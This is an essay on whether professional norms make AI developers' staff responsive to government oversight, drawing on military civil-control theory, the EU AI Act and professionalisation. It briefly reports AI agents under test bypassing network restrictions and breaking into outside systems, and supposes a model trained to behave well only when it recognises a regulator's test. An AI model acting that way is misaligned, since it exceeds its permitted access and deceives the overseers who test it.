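# Professional norms and the responsiveness of AI developers' staff to government oversight

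## What responsiveness to government means for AI staff

A handful of companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on their own. Governments increasingly want a say in what these companies build, sell and switch off. An official can order a company to withdraw a model, but the company's engineers hold the access rights, know which servers run it, and are usually the first to learn that something has gone wrong. Government control of AI therefore depends in part on how those employees understand their job, including whom they obey, whom they are honest with, and what they would refuse to do.

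Doctors, civil engineers and military officers have professional norms, which are standards of conduct that members of an occupation hold each other to, whatever their employer wants. It is an open question whether AI engineers and researchers have comparable norms, and whether such norms would make them more or less useful to a government. Responsiveness here means how promptly and fully staff carry out lawful government direction, and how candidly they inform officials. It does not require agreement, so an engineer who thinks an order is foolish, says so, and carries it out by the deadline is fully responsive.

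### The companies and the bodies that oversee them

The main developers are these:

- OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it.
- Anthropic makes the Claude models.
- Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes Gemini.
- Meta, the owner of Facebook, trains its own models.
- Microsoft trains models too, and rents computing power to other developers.
- xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes Grok; some writers now call it SpaceXAI.
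- DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are among the leading Chinese developers.

On the other side stand public bodies with very different powers, and one private evaluator:

- The US Commerce Department controls exports of sensitive technology through its Bureau of Industry and Security.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the US government under voluntary agreements.
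- The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, buys AI and sets terms for its use.
- The European Commission enforces the EU's AI Act, with an AI Office for the most advanced models.
- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models for the British government.
- The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established, gives advice.
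- METR, a private non-profit, evaluates models and has no state power.

### From the regulator's letter to the engineer's keyboard

Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, such as one it considers dangerous. A provider that deliberately or negligently fails to comply risks a fine under *Article 101* of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had its enforcement powers over the most advanced models since 2 August 2026.

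The company's lawyers and policy staff act first. The AI Office may open a structured dialogue before any request goes out, and if the company offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. Much of what officials know at that stage comes from these employees. If a request still comes, someone senior has to decide that the company will comply, and by when.

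It is not always obvious who that person is. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) distinguish technical control, which means that someone can stop the system, from institutional control, which means that an identifiable person has the information, authority, independence and time to decide whether to stop it. They ask developers to name the person responsible for each such decision and to show that somebody has used or tested a way to stop the system. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary companion to the AI Act, sets a weaker standard. Companies that sign it commit to assigning and documenting responsibility for systemic risk at every level of the organisation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025).

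Managers then turn the decision into a plan. In *Deployment Corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) borrow a template from cybersecurity, in which the manager of a security operations centre, typically staffed around the clock, takes serious cases to the chief information security officer. Their scheme begins with an alarm inside the company, whereas a government order goes first to senior management, but much the same people would do the work. They would have to choose among measures of very different severity: blocking certain users, capping how often anyone queries the model, removing features, forbidding some uses, or shutting the model down, which at the extreme means destroying it. An order to "restrict" a model, without more detail, leaves most of that choice to the company.

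The engineers, who come last, would carry out a withdrawal using several of the steps that *AI Security Priorities* (2026) says a provider may need to take in a security incident: isolating the servers that answer requests, revoking the access that customers' software has to the model, freezing the systems that adapt it to new tasks, or rolling back to an earlier version that the company knows is safe. Other staff write to customers and look for a substitute for those that cannot lose the model overnight, such as an emergency service. Somebody also has to tell the Commission that the company has withdrawn the model.

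When a government tells a developer to withdraw a model, engineers and their managers settle details that no official will have thought of, such as whether the withdrawal covers versions that customers have adapted or copies that the company's own researchers use. Two teams could both report that the work is done after withdrawing different sets of versions and copies.

Staff cannot always withdraw a model when a government asks them to. O'Brien and colleagues limit their scheme to models that the developer still controls. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, and no employee can recall it. Developers have also prepared little for halting the models they do control. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) compared the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with Microsoft's internal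 standard and found no developer's framework that provides for halting a model already running. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) records that xAI, which was not in that comparison, mentioned a temporary full shutdown in its framework, but only as something it "may" do.

More often, staff who would comply with a government order seem to have none to carry out. Perez examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found no stop of any kind in roughly 80 per cent of them. For informational, economic and societal harms, the legal authority to intervene was mostly missing. For physical harms and for systems that act on their own, it was mostly the technical means. The 80 per cent figure is rough because two language models coded the incidents.

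### Three parts of responsiveness

Responsiveness has three parts: carrying out government directions, being candid with officials, and not evading or obstructing oversight. Staff can do well on one and badly on another.

Carrying out direction is the visible part of responsiveness, and it requires both speed and completeness. If a company ordered to withdraw a model removes it from the public website but lets large customers use it for another two weeks, it has only partly complied. An engineer who openly refuses the task and accepts the consequences fails only in this part, since managers and officials know about the refusal and can look for someone else. Shirking is worse from the government's point of view, because the employee does less than the order required and lets everyone believe otherwise.

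Candour means telling officials the truth, including what they did not know to ask about. EU law treats answering a request differently from volunteering information. A provider that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request faces the same maximum fine as one that ignores a withdrawal request. Companies have often been left to decide whether to volunteer bad news. xAI's framework, for example, promised only that the company "may" notify the authorities of an imminent threat if it decides this is warranted, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* counts that wording as a weakness.

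Even honest staff cannot report a problem they have not recognised. In 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI bypassed network restrictions and broke into outside systems. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. A habit of reporting oddities before anyone can explain them might have helped.

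Volkswagen is the obvious example of evasion. Its managers and engineers programmed diesel cars to cheat emissions tests. Perez records a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion for the company and prison sentences of forty and eighty-four months for two individuals. Nobody at Volkswagen had refused anything, and the cars appeared to comply when tested. An AI developer would be doing the equivalent if it trained a model to behave well whenever it recognised a regulator's test.

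A company may openly oppose an order while obeying it, by suing, lobbying, or attacking the order in public, as Anthropic did in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Moving abroad is harder to classify. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) includes relocation to places with weaker rules among the ways companies undermine state power, but relocating is often legal.

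### Four kinds of government demand

Staff who are told that "the government wants this" need to know what kind of demand it is. A general law or a binding order creates a legal duty. A contract term binds only those who sign it, and informal pressure creates no legal duty.

| Demand | Example | Legal duty of the firm | Legal duty of the individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| General law | The EU AI Act's rules for providers of general-purpose models | Yes, once the rules apply | Only where the law addresses individuals or makes the conduct a crime |
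| Specific binding order | A regulator's order to withdraw a named model | Yes, often at once | Mostly indirect, through the employer's instructions; direct where taking part in a breach is a crime |
| Contract term | A clause allowing a defence ministry "any lawful use" of a model | Only after the firm has signed | None to the government, unless the employee has signed something too |
| Informal pressure | A request from officials to delay a release | None | None |

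Fines under Article 101 of the EU AI Act fall on the provider, so an engineer at a company that defies the Commission isn't fined. In practice, most employees have a duty to carry out a government order only when their employer tells them to. If the employer decides to ignore the order, the engineer may have little personal legal reason to object. The main exception is criminal law, under which two Volkswagen employees were convicted over the company's emissions cheating. The EU Code doesn't require employees to speak up, but it gives some protection to those who do. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that signatories commit not to retaliate against employees who take concerns about systemic risk to the oversight authorities.

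Even specialists disagree about whether a government demand is mandatory or voluntary. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI. Fried, in *Who Governs the Machine?*, a paper for the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, says it requires American companies to give the government access to their newest models before release. Perez quotes a clause stating that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models, and Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* describes the mechanism as voluntary collaboration. The clause is better evidence than either description. OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request, under protest but, according to Perez, under voluntary agreements that go back to 2024.

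Companies have reason to give in even to demands their staff are legally free to refuse, because refusing may endanger the business. *Non-State Entities and National Security* (Kris, 2026) lists equity stakes, research funding, broadcast licences and investigations among the means the US government has recently used to press private organisations. After Anthropic refused to drop two contractual limits on military use, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk.

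### Why "lawful" may be uncertain on the day

Direction is lawful when whoever issues it has the legal power to do so. Sometimes only a court can settle whether a specific order is lawful, months after staff have had to act. Perez writes that in almost every field of regulation, from aviation to export control, agencies can issue stop orders that take effect without a judge's prior approval, and courts review them afterwards. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, within days of a second crash and before any finding of cause. If it had needed a court's permission, the aircraft might have kept flying in the meantime.

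Acting that quickly means that some orders fail on review. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the US Department of the Interior halted deepwater drilling for six months. A district court blocked the moratorium because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew the order and issued a second to the same effect. The district court held the department in contempt, but an appeal court reversed that finding in 2013. Meanwhile, rigs had left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. A drilling engineer trying only to obey the law would have received several different answers about what it required.

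Orders about AI are likely to raise more doubts of this sort, because officials often rely on laws that predate the technology. When the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's models in June 2026, Hoefer (2026) asked in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* what the "export" was when customers only send questions to a model and receive answers.

The conventional advice is to comply now and sue later, but the case for immediate compliance depends partly on whether anyone can undo what the order requires. The advice suits a withdrawal order fairly well, since a company can put a model back on sale, although it may never recover the lost revenue. It is much less suitable when the order is to hand over a dissident's messages, because a later judgment will not make them private again. EU law gives companies some protection before they pay a fine. The Commission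 must share its preliminary findings and hear the provider before it imposes one, and the Court of Justice may then cancel, reduce or increase it.

### Two opposed dangers

One danger is that private individuals put themselves above elected government. Kris, writing about technology companies in national security, says they "don't answer to the voters", and he applies this equally to Elon Musk, who limited state access to his Starlink satellite service in the Ukraine war, and to Anthropic's executives. Fried argues that whether something counts as a weapon, or whether a human is meaningfully in the loop, is a legal and political judgement that democracies give to legislatures, courts and military authorities. If every supplier writes its own restrictions, an operation may satisfy one company's policy and breach another's in the middle of a crisis, and a supplier that can cut off service has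 something close to a veto over the state. By the same reasoning, a few dozen engineers whom nobody can replace could exercise that veto with even less accountability than their chief executive.

Suppliers have always been free to refuse to sell to a government, and refusing is different from overruling it. The argument is strongest where the state has no alternative supplier, so Kris suggests that defence and intelligence agencies buy from several vendors, even if this is somewhat less efficient.

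The opposite danger is that staff help a government abuse its power. Singh and Reuel list surveillance, political monitoring and propaganda among the services AI companies can provide to strengthen a state. Kris worries that the same firms now serve both the security services and much of private life, so a government that makes them obey it for defence also gains influence over news, science and markets. A government that wants to watch its critics needs people to build and maintain the tools. Their reluctance can be a real obstacle, which would disappear if they were very responsive to government.

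Kris sees no reason to expect these two dangers to cancel out, and a country could well suffer from both at once. The two dangers also affect the three parts of responsiveness unequally. An accurate report to officials about a model's faults helps a conscientious government a great deal and an oppressive one rather little. The conflict lies in carrying out direction, where staff most need a limit they did not invent themselves. Kris argues similarly that if companies may not restrict what the state does with their products, public law may have to restrict it more firmly.

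## How professional norms can secure obedience to civil authority

Soldiers are the best-studied case of specialists whom a government needs and cannot easily supervise. An army strong enough to defeat a country's enemies is also strong enough to overthrow or ignore its government. Officers in established democracies still obey most of the time. Three American books offer the best-known explanations: Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957), Morris Janowitz's *The Professional Soldier* (1960) and Peter Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003). Huntington and Janowitz credit the norms of the military profession, but disagree about what those norms should be. Feaver puts more weight on monitoring and the threat of punishment.

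### Huntington: autonomy in exchange for neutrality

Huntington, a political scientist, classed military officers, but no other members of the military, as professionals alongside doctors and lawyers because they have three characteristics. Expertise is specialised knowledge that takes long study to acquire, which for officers means the "management of violence". Responsibility is a duty to society, which relies on the officers' skill and is their only proper client. Corporateness is the sense of belonging to a distinct body that controls entry and promotion and upholds its own standards.

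Huntington argues that professionalism produces obedience through a bargain. Civilian leaders decide when to use force and for what ends, and they leave the planning and conduct of operations to the officers. In return, the officers stay out of politics. The political scientist Risa Brooks (2020), in *Paradoxes of Professionalism*, adds that officers who spend their careers perfecting a craft come to see political activity as contrary to who they are. They can then serve leaders they dislike. The Washington Examiner's *Democracy at Arms* quotes Huntington's claim that truly professional officers will obey "any civilian group which secures legitimate authority".

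Huntington called this objective control and contrasted it with subjective control, which ties officers to the interests or outlook of whichever group is in power. He preferred objective control because he thought it made the armed forces politically weak but left them strong in battle.

Officers still learn Huntington's doctrine. Risa Brooks quotes an American major general who says soldiers have grown up on "Huntingtonian logic" since they were junior lieutenants. Jordan Beavis, writing for the Australian Army's research centre, recounts that the then Chief of Army called Huntington's theories "foundational" in September 2024, when he set out what the army should mean by a profession.

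A government that applied objective control to AI would decide which risks are unacceptable and when a company must withdraw a model, but leave the testing methods and the shutdown procedure to engineers. The engineers would carry out a withdrawal in the same way whether they had voted for the government or detested it. This arrangement might appeal to officials who lack the knowledge to dictate technical details and to engineers who dislike interference.

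It is hard to decide where the technical part of a decision ends. When President Obama reviewed American strategy in Afghanistan in 2009, his commander there, General Stanley McChrystal, pressed for a large and controversial increase in troops. Military leaders also appealed for support in Congress and the press, and the public came to see them as leaving the president little choice. Ten years later, Risa Brooks reports, McChrystal reflected that he should perhaps have made do with fewer troops, but that as a "technician" he had needed the larger number to achieve his objectives. He thought he was giving technical advice, but it narrowed the president's choices. An engineer who picks the test score above which a model counts as dangerous is in a similar position, because this seemingly technical choice settles how much risk the public will bear.

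Risa Brooks also finds Huntington's argument circular. Huntington measures professionalism partly by the absence of political behaviour, so his claim that professionalism produces neutrality is close to true by definition. This can do practical harm, because an officer who is sure of being a professional may conclude that nothing he does can be political, and so never examine his own conduct. Brooks adds that Huntington took a rosy view of professions that was common in the 1950s. By the 1970s sociologists were pointing out that professions also defend their members' status and market position, so specialists who ask for autonomy may be protecting the public, themselves, or both.

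Not all officers hold the norm of neutrality firmly. Risa Brooks cites a survey of more than 4,000 serving US Army officers in which many endorsed neutrality, but a large segment saw nothing wrong with criticising civilian leaders. In a 2013 survey of veterans who had held senior positions, 23 per cent thought an officer should resist carrying out an "unwise" order even at the risk of a court martial. Huntington expected officers to defer on such orders, which are unwise but not illegal.

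Huntington's theory also fits the historical record poorly. He believed that the United States could survive a long Cold War only by exchanging its liberal values for conservative ones that suited its soldiers. Feaver later checked the record and concluded that, by many of Huntington's own indicators, civilians never adopted objective control (quoted in the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld*), yet the country prevailed. Atkinson (2023), in a law review article, says the central paradox of Huntington's book is that it starts by telling officers to obey any legally legitimate government and ends by promising security and redemption to nations that adopt military values. AI researchers could similarly begin by asking for autonomy in technical matters and end by expecting everyone else to adopt their view of which risks matter.

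### Janowitz: obedience through ties to society

Janowitz, a sociologist, agreed that officers should be professionals and avoid party politics, but he did not think they could avoid politics altogether. He thought the line between war and peace was fading and armies were becoming what he called constabulary forces, which do more than fight conventional wars. Officers in such a force constantly make decisions with political consequences, so they need to understand politics and share many of their society's values. Janowitz expected officers' education and a code of military honour to instil the necessary restraint.

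According to the legal scholar Rosa Brooks (2025), in *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy*, Janowitz warned that if the armed forces drifted too far from civilian culture, their institutional needs might diverge from those of the people they protect. He wanted civilians and officers to make decisions together, while Huntington wanted each side to keep to its own field. This disagreement began before either man wrote his book. Early in the twentieth century, General John McAuley Palmer defended an army of citizen-soldiers against the followers of General Emory Upton, who wanted a standing force of professionals.

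Some of the evidence Rosa Brooks collects would have troubled Janowitz. Veterans fell from 18 per cent of American adults in 1980 to 6 per cent today. Half of all active-duty troops live in six Southern states. Recent research suggests that military personnel increasingly regard their institution as morally superior to civilian society and have less respect for their civilian leaders. Brooks is cautious about this evidence, since survey questions change over the years and nobody has shown that such attitudes reliably change what the armed forces do.

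Huntington and Janowitz would give a government opposite advice about AI staff. Huntington's approach would keep engineers to engineering and discourage them from forming a professional opinion on policy. Janowitz's would bring them into contact with officials and the public, for example through periods of work in government, so that they understood why an order had been given and whom it was meant to protect. Janowitz's approach suits candour better, because an engineer who knows what a regulator is worried about can volunteer a relevant fact, whereas one who has learned to leave policy to others may not see that it is relevant. Its drawback is that obedience based on sympathy with the government's aims may weaken when the government changes.

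### Feaver: working, shirking and the right to be wrong

Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, objects that Huntington and Janowitz both rely on voluntary submission. In Huntington's account, officers submit because civilians leave them alone, and in Janowitz's, because they share civilian values. Neither explains how a defence minister gets a particular order carried out.

Feaver borrows his model from economics. A principal, such as an employer, hires an agent to act for it but cannot see everything the agent does. The agent is "working" when it diligently pursues the assigned task and "shirking" when it does something else. *Agency Theory*, an article on whether Feaver's model suits African states, stresses that shirking in this sense need not involve laziness. A general who vigorously pursues a campaign that his government did not want is also shirking.

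Feaver separates getting the job done from staying in charge. The job is getting done if the armed forces do what civilians told them to do, with full effort and reasonable competence. Civilians are still in charge if they make the important decisions themselves and choose which decisions to delegate, and if the armed forces avoid anything that would undermine civilian supremacy in the long run. AI staff could do well by one standard and badly by the other. For example, a team ordered to withdraw a model might do so overnight and without a fault, but only after deciding for itself which customers' versions the order covered, when that decision belonged to the regulator.

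Advice gives agents another way to shirk. *Agency Theory* compares officers to a car mechanic who knows what is wrong with the engine and profits from the most expensive repair. Officers who dislike a mission can exaggerate its drawbacks. Similarly, AI engineers could tell an official that withdrawing a system would take six weeks and cut off hospitals, when they could do it safely in five days. This would not be disobedience, because the official has not yet given an order, and the advice may keep the official from ever giving one. A government that checks only whether staff carry out its orders will miss this kind of shirking.

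Feaver argues that whether agents work or shirk depends on how far their preferences differ from the principal's, whether they expect civilians to catch them shirking, and whether they expect civilians to punish them. He thinks earlier principal-agent theorists were wrong to assume that punishment is automatic. A president may hesitate to dismiss a popular general, and a regulator may hesitate to act against the only team that understands a model. Honour still matters in Feaver's account, but as one of several preferences. Officers also care about which policies the government adopts, and they want to be left alone.

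Feaver holds officers to a strict standard. "In a democracy, civilians have the right to be wrong," he writes, so officers may argue against a plan as hard as they like but must then carry it out faithfully. Responsive AI staff meet much the same standard.

*Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age* (Coletta and Feaver, 2006) argues that as new technology lets civilians watch operations more closely, officers who feel their autonomy disappearing will bargain more over how many resources the president commits to a crisis. Closer monitoring then moves resistance to an earlier stage, where it is harder to distinguish from honest advice, instead of simply increasing obedience. *Principled Agents* (2017) also examines the bargaining that takes place between advising on a policy and executing it, and adds that the American armed services interpret ambiguous policy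 according to their own cultures. If AI companies are similar, cultural differences may be one reason two teams carry out the same vague order differently.

### Friedrich and Finer: inner standards or outside sanctions

Two political scientists had already had much the same argument about civilian officials. In 1940 Carl Friedrich, of Harvard, argued that modern government had become too technical for legislators to specify what officials should do, so officials inevitably make policy as they carry it out. He concluded that a responsible official responds to both technical knowledge and public feeling. Fellow specialists do much to keep him responsive to technical knowledge, because they can tell when he has ignored it and a minister often cannot.

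Herman Finer argued in 1941 that officials' consciences and professional standards were no substitute for accountability. He took responsibility to mean answering to someone else who can correct or dismiss you. An official may be sincere but mistaken, and his colleagues may share the mistake. Finer worried about officials who do too much as well as those who do too little, since a zealous expert may impose something the public never asked for. He therefore wanted elected representatives to direct officials in as much detail as was technically feasible.

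Friedrich's premise fits AI well, because an engineer is far more likely than a minister to notice that another engineer has rigged a safety test. Finer's objection fits too, because a small community of specialists can agree among themselves and still disagree with everyone else. Finer accepted that conscience matters, but thought it worked best when outside control was strict and decayed when control was slack. This implies that a government should not treat professional norms as a reason to stop checking.

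### A worked example

A simple inequality puts the two kinds of influence side by side. It is an illustration in the spirit of Feaver's model, with invented numbers, and does not come from his book. An employee who has been told to carry out a government order complies when

g ≤ m × s × p + n

Here g is what the employee gains by shirking, such as time saved or the satisfaction of keeping a favourite model running. The chance of detection is m, the chance of punishment after detection is s, and the size of the penalty is p. Their product is the expected penalty, which Finer cared about. The last term, n, is the internal penalty for breaking a professional norm, such as guilt or the loss of self-respect, and is what Friedrich and Huntington relied on.

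Let g be 10 throughout. If m is 0.2, s is 0.5 and p is 40, the expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.5 × 40 = 4, so the employee complies only if n is at least 10 − 4 = 6.

| Situation | m | s | p | Expected penalty | Smallest n that secures compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.2 | 0.5 | 40 | 4 | 6 |
| Inspectors double the chance of detection | 0.4 | 0.5 | 40 | 8 | 2 |
| The employee withholds a fact that officials would rarely discover | 0.05 | 0.5 | 40 | 1 | 9 |
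| The employee could easily find another job, so the penalty hurts less | 0.2 | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 9 |

Doubling the chance of detection lowers the required n from 6 to 2, so a government that can inspect well relies much less on the profession. But some conduct is harder to inspect than others. Officials can check whether a model is still on sale, but they may never learn that an engineer noticed something odd and kept quiet. Norms therefore matter more for candour than for the visible execution of orders.

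So far n has been positive, because the norm favoured obedience. When the profession regards an order as wrong, obeying it breaks the norm, so shirking eases the employee's conscience and n is negative. If n is −5, the expected penalty has to reach 15, which means that with s and p as in the starting case, the chance of detection has to rise from 0.2 to 0.75. If n is −12, the expected penalty has to reach 22, but even certain detection would raise it only to 20. The government would have to punish more often or more harshly, or give up. A strong profession therefore makes it easier for the government to secure compliance with orders its members accept, but harder with orders they reject.

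Professional norms that impede government orders are welcome when the order is to build a tool for tracking dissidents, but not when it is to withdraw a dangerous model. Much also depends on whether the profession separately condemns deception. An engineer who believes that an order is wrong, but that lying to officials is wrong too, has a reason to refuse openly instead of shirking.

The inequality treats m and n as independent, but they may not be. Some economists think close supervision "crowds out" an employee's own motivation, so that people who feel distrusted stop making an effort for its own sake. Suppose n was 6 in the starting case, just enough for compliance, and the new inspections reduce it to 1. The expected penalty has risen to 8, but the total is now only 9, so an employee who used to comply begins to shirk.

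The evidence suggests that professional norms can secure obedience to civil authority, but that this is not the usual result. Dickinson and Villeval (2004), in *Does Monitoring Decrease Work Effort?*, ran a laboratory experiment in which people did a real task under supervision, and most worked harder when monitored, as agency theory predicts. They argue that monitoring can also crowd out effort, depending on the nature of the employment relationship. In a field experiment at telephone call centres, a significant fraction of employees took advantage of weaker monitoring, while a substantial proportion did not respond to changes in monitoring at all. How employees responded was related to how they felt the company treated them in general. None of these people were handling government orders, so the results are better evidence of how responses to oversight can vary than of how common each response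 would be in an AI company.

### Where the comparison with soldiers breaks down

AI staff differ from soldiers in ways that mostly weaken a government's control over them. An officer has only one lawful employer for his main skill, his own country's armed forces, whereas an AI researcher works for a private company and can move to a competitor. A court martial can imprison a soldier for disobeying a lawful order. An AI engineer who ignores an instruction usually risks dismissal at worst, and the company decides whether to dismiss. In the inequality, both s and p are therefore lower. If the company wants the order to fail, it may reward the engineer for shirking, which also raises g.

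American officers also swear an oath to the Constitution, which gives them some guidance when civilian authorities disagree. On 12 January 2021, six days after a crowd attacked the Capitol, the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the attack a direct assault on the constitutional process and wrote that Joe Biden would be inaugurated in accordance with the Constitution. Rosa Brooks reads this as subordination to the Constitution, though she notes that it could look like a rebuke to Donald Trump, who was still their commander-in-chief. AI staff have no comparable oath to rank their loyalties, although their employer may face demands from US, EU and UK authorities at the same time.

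Resignation means something different in the armed forces than at an AI developer. Risa Brooks argues that a general who resigns in protest can subvert civilian control, because doing so may mobilise public opposition and make the policy too difficult to pursue. Yet the share of senior veterans who thought it appropriate to leave the service over an unwise order rose from 28 per cent in surveys of the late 1990s to 63 per cent by 2013. Different organisations ran the surveys, so part of the rise may reflect who was asked.

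AI staff never promised to serve the state, so it would be unreasonable to hold them to the standard of someone who did. In a free country, people may leave a private job for any reason. But if everyone who can safely shut down a system quits on the day the government orders a shutdown, the effect is the same as if they had refused. A company can guard against this by training substitutes and writing down the procedure, without restricting anyone's freedom to quit.

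Private military contractors may be a closer parallel to AI staff than officers are, because they too do sensitive work for a company that has the government as a customer. They guard bases and convoys, train local forces and maintain weapons, some for the Defense Department and others for the CIA or the State Department. Rosa Brooks finds that using them often obscures what the government is doing and helps the executive branch evade checks by Congress and the courts. Contractors can therefore make a government less accountable even while doing everything it asks.

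Her larger complaint is that scholars of civil-military relations focus too narrowly on the armed forces. They did so because armies once had a near-monopoly on the means of coercing a whole society, but she argues that this is no longer true. Cyberattacks can close hospitals and pipelines, AI-generated disinformation can be used to frighten or blackmail people, and the American armed forces rely on Elon Musk's Starlink satellites. Even if generals are thoroughly obedient, this kind of power may go unsupervised.

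Rosa Brooks's most telling example involves technical staff. In January 2025 President Trump set up the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) under Musk, who brought in a small group of computer experts from outside government. With the president's authority and access to the right systems, they rapidly took control of federal payroll, personnel and data systems. Within weeks the administration had put thousands of employees on leave and frozen or cancelled billions of dollars in spending. Agencies that had resisted what they saw as unlawful initiatives in Trump's first term now quickly complied. Lawsuits were still pending when Brooks wrote, but she thought the situation had already changed permanently.

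The DOGE engineers were highly responsive to an elected president, in the sense that they carried out his direction. Their case shows why obedience to "civil authority" is too loose a norm for people who run powerful computer systems. Civil authority includes the legislature that appropriated the money and the courts that can halt an unlawful order, and a norm of obedience that leaves them out amounts to loyalty to whoever controls the executive branch.

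The armed forces offer limited reassurance on this point. In the first two months of his second term, Trump dismissed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the senior uniformed lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force, whose offices advise commanders on what is lawful. Rosa Brooks writes that civilians are now "most assuredly controlling the military", but warns that this guarantees neither democracy nor human rights. An officer who is unsure whether an order is lawful can at least ask lawyers the military employs to answer that question. An AI engineer would normally have to ask the company's lawyers, who represent the company rather than the engineer.

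## Whether AI engineers and researchers form a profession

Huntington could assume that officers belong to a profession because armies have their own academies, courts and promotion rules, and nobody else may do an officer's work. AI staff have no equivalent. Many hold firm views about how to build AI responsibly, and some of those views are common across companies. But sociologists expect a profession to have some control over who does the work and what happens to people who do it badly, and this control is what a government could use.

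### Who controls the work

The American sociologist Andrew Abbott argued in *The System of Professions* (1988) that the study of professions should focus on the link between an occupation and its work. He called this link jurisdiction, meaning a recognised claim to diagnose a certain kind of problem, reason about it and treat it. Occupations make such claims in law, in public opinion and in the workplace, and can succeed in one while failing in another. On a busy hospital ward, for example, nurses may do things that the law reserves for doctors. One occupation usually gains jurisdiction at another's expense, as psychiatrists did when they took over much of the clergy's work of helping people with personal troubles.

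The most important judgement to control in AI is whether a model is safe enough to release. Machine-learning researchers have a strong claim to that judgement inside the companies, since few other people can design the tests, but they have no legal claim to it. In the United States, a licensed engineer normally has to seal the plans for a bridge, so an official knows whose judgement the plans represent. An AI developer can send a researcher, a lawyer or a policy manager to the regulator, and officials may never learn that the researchers disagreed.

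Eliot Freidson described three ways of controlling work in *Professionalism: The Third Logic* (2001). In a market, customers decide what they want and whom to pay for it. In a bureaucracy, managers decide. Under professional control, members of the occupation decide among themselves. They can do this because they run the training, use credentials to keep out competitors, and claim to care more about good work than about money. Real jobs mix all three. A hospital surgeon answers to managers about budgets, but mainly to other surgeons about how to operate.

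The market and company bureaucracy mostly control AI work. Companies bid against each other for well-known researchers, and managers decide what those researchers work on and which results they may publish. Fellow specialists have little power over someone beyond damaging their reputation. A profession usually has a body that sets standards for all its members, whoever employs them. Without such a body, a government that wants every AI engineer to keep records of dangerous test results has to persuade or compel each company separately.

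Julia Evetts, a British sociologist, noticed that employers had also begun to use the language of professionalism. She called this organisational professionalism. Employers impose standards through job descriptions, targets and performance reviews, and appeal to their staff to be "professional" about meeting them. In occupational professionalism, by contrast, practitioners set the standards themselves and colleagues enforce them. Employees may take equal pride in meeting either set of standards, but the two conflict when an employer wants something that colleagues elsewhere would condemn.

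Jobs in AI ethics mostly fit Evetts's organisational type. Rismani and Moon (2023), in *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, analysed 79 job postings from March 2020 to March 2022 and interviewed 14 people in such jobs. They identified seven occupations, including engineers who build tools for monitoring bias and directors who spread ethical principles through a company. They had to infer the duties and qualifications from the postings and interviews because nobody had settled what the jobs were for. An ethics specialist has no outside body to appeal to if the employer rewrites the job description.

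### Physicians, civil engineers and AI staff

Physicians and licensed civil engineers are useful comparisons because their work can kill strangers. The table covers the United States.

| Criterion | Physicians | Licensed civil engineers | AI engineers and researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Medical degree and supervised residency | Usually an accredited degree, about four years' experience and two examinations | Often a doctorate, plus know-how that employers keep secret |
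| Control of entry | State licence; practising without one is a crime | State licence to seal plans or offer services to the public | None beyond the employer's decision to hire |
| Code | Medical boards' rules and the American Medical Association's code | State rules of conduct and engineering societies' codes | Voluntary codes of computing societies, and company policies |
| Discipline | A state board can suspend or revoke the licence | A state board can suspend or revoke the licence | An employer can dismiss; a conference can reject a paper |
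| Duty to the public | Includes reporting some diseases and injuries to the authorities | Public safety comes first, even against an employer's wishes | Many people profess one, but no professional body enforces it |

AI researchers most resemble a profession in their specialised knowledge. Of 4,260 surveyed by University College London, 71 per cent had doctorates, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). But the largest AI developers keep secret much of what they know about training their newest models, whereas surgeons publish their techniques, so surgeons anywhere can criticise them. An engineer who doubts a decision may therefore be unable to discuss it with the few outsiders who could judge it.

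Only employers control entry to AI work. When Rismani and Moon searched the US government's catalogue of 923 occupations, they found no title such as machine learning engineer or AI ethics manager. An earlier attempt to license software engineers suggests that practitioners may not want more control over entry. Texas began licensing them in 1998, and the national council of engineering boards introduced a software examination in 2013. The council dropped the examination in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society of computer scientists, had opposed licensing as premature because it doubted that a licence could guarantee reliable software.

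The ACM's code of ethics makes the public good the paramount consideration, in almost the same words as the codes of engineering societies. The ACM can expel a member who breaks its code, but that person can keep working as before, whereas an engineer can lose their licence. In 1981 two walkways in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City fell into a crowded lobby and killed 114 people. The engineers had approved a change to the hanging rods that doubled the load on a critical connection. Prosecutors brought no criminal charges, but Missouri revoked the licences of the two engineers responsible.

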